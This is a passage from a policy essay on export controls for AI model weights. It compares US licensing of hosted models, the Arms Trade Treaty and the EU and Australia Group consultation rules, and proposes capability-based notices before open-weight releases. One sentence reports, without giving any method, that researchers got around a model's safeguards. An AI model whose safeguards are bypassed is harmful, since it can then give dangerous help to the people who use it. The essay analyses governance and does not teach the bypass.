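The US government never enforced the control. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that contained it. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement deals with hardware and, among other things, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China.

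The United States therefore has no standing export category for model weights, but it has used export controls against particular models. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

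That order concerned hosted models, which American officials had traditionally treated more leniently than downloads. For years, BIS considered it an export to offer software for download abroad, but not to let foreigners use it on an American server, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The odd result in 2026 is that the government has stopped foreigners from using a hosted model that its developer could switch off, while the general exemption for published technology still covers models that nobody can recall once they are released.

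### Asking before supplying what another state refused

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires an exporting state to assess each proposed sale of conventional arms. Under Article 6, the state must refuse if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, Article 7 requires it to consider whether the weapons could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also consider measures to reduce the risk, and may not authorise the sale if an "overriding" risk remains.

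Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty contains no exception for a buyer who could go to another supplier. When judging the sale's effect on peace and security, an exporter might still argue that a refusal would send the buyer to a less scrupulous supplier. The treaty leaves some room for this argument because it does not define "overriding" risk. But the assessment concerns what the buyer could do with the exporter's own weapons, so it is a test of absolute risk.

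The treaty doesn't cover AI models, and its procedure assumes a known buyer and an exporter that keeps some influence after the first delivery. A state that learns something alarming may reassess an authorisation and stop further shipments, including the spare parts that a fighter aircraft needs for decades. A developer has no similar control over weights it has released. Switching to a competitor's product is also easier for a model's user, who can do it in an afternoon, than for an air force.

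Other arrangements deal with substitution directly by making it harder for states to undercut each other. A binding 2008 EU decision requires a member state that refuses an arms export licence to tell the other members why. If another member wants to approve an essentially identical sale within three years, it must first consult the state that refused. It may still approve the sale, but must then explain its reasons in detail. Commercial interests must not affect how it applies the common risk criteria.

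The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 governments, applies a similar rule to materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If one member has refused an export, another should consult it before approving essentially the same goods for essentially the same customer. The Wassenaar Arrangement is looser. Its members report such an approval to the others within 60 days, but need not consult before granting it.

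These arrangements address the argument that someone else would supply the buyer. A single refusal may well achieve nothing if a competitor soon fills the order, so the competitor's government must find out why the first state refused before deciding whether to allow the sale. Each government still makes the final decision on its own exports, which is probably why governments were willing to join. It is hard to know how often a consultation has stopped a sale, because governments keep the details confidential.

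A version for open weights would need a different trigger, because the arms rules apply when the same goods are going to the same customer, and published weights have no particular customer. Governments could instead define the trigger by capability. If Britain postponed a release because the modified model gave novices serious help with a pathogen, it would tell the other members which capability caused concern and how its testers measured it. A member with a similar model would then consult Britain before allowing publication.

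Three years would be far too long for such a notice. Models improve and defences change within months, so a refusal might need renewing every six months or so. The notices would be sensitive, because they would reveal what a company's unreleased model can do. Members would also have to trust that a competitor's government was not inventing a danger to hold back a foreign company. Sharing the test method would help, since the other side could repeat the test on its own model.

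The larger difficulty is that China, home to many of the leading open-weight developers, belongs to neither the Australia Group nor the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under an arrangement without China, American and European governments could accurately say that an outsider might publish anyway. China does belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow a similar practice for equipment with both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses, so it has no objection in principle to such consultation. Two or three governments could also start with an informal promise to call each other before a dangerous release.

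### When availability abroad should count

The three fields support giving availability abroad some legal weight when a state can prove it. In the etching case, officials visited China to check the claim, and in the coal case, the court rejected the Bureau's analysis for lack of evidence. A government defending a model release has less excuse than either agency for relying on unsupported claims, because it can download the foreign model for free. It should be able to produce the results of its own tests, dated before the release.

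The tests must show equivalence both in the ability that makes the model dangerous and in how cheaply and easily attackers can use it. The export rules similarly compare the characteristics relevant to a control's purpose.

Foreign availability is a good reason for release only if it is permanent, as it is for weights that many people have already copied. A model hosted abroad is a much weaker reason, since its provider or government can withdraw it overnight, as happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Because the state's own release is equally permanent, the state should bear the risk of any remaining doubt about equivalence.

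Efforts to coordinate matter most while the other model is unpublished and both governments can still agree to hold back. The American override suggests a reasonable limit, because negotiators have a fixed period to reach agreement, after which the talks are treated as having failed. Once the foreign weights are public, further talks may affect the next model but cannot change the comparison for the published one, and a state with proof of equivalence should not have to wait for those talks.
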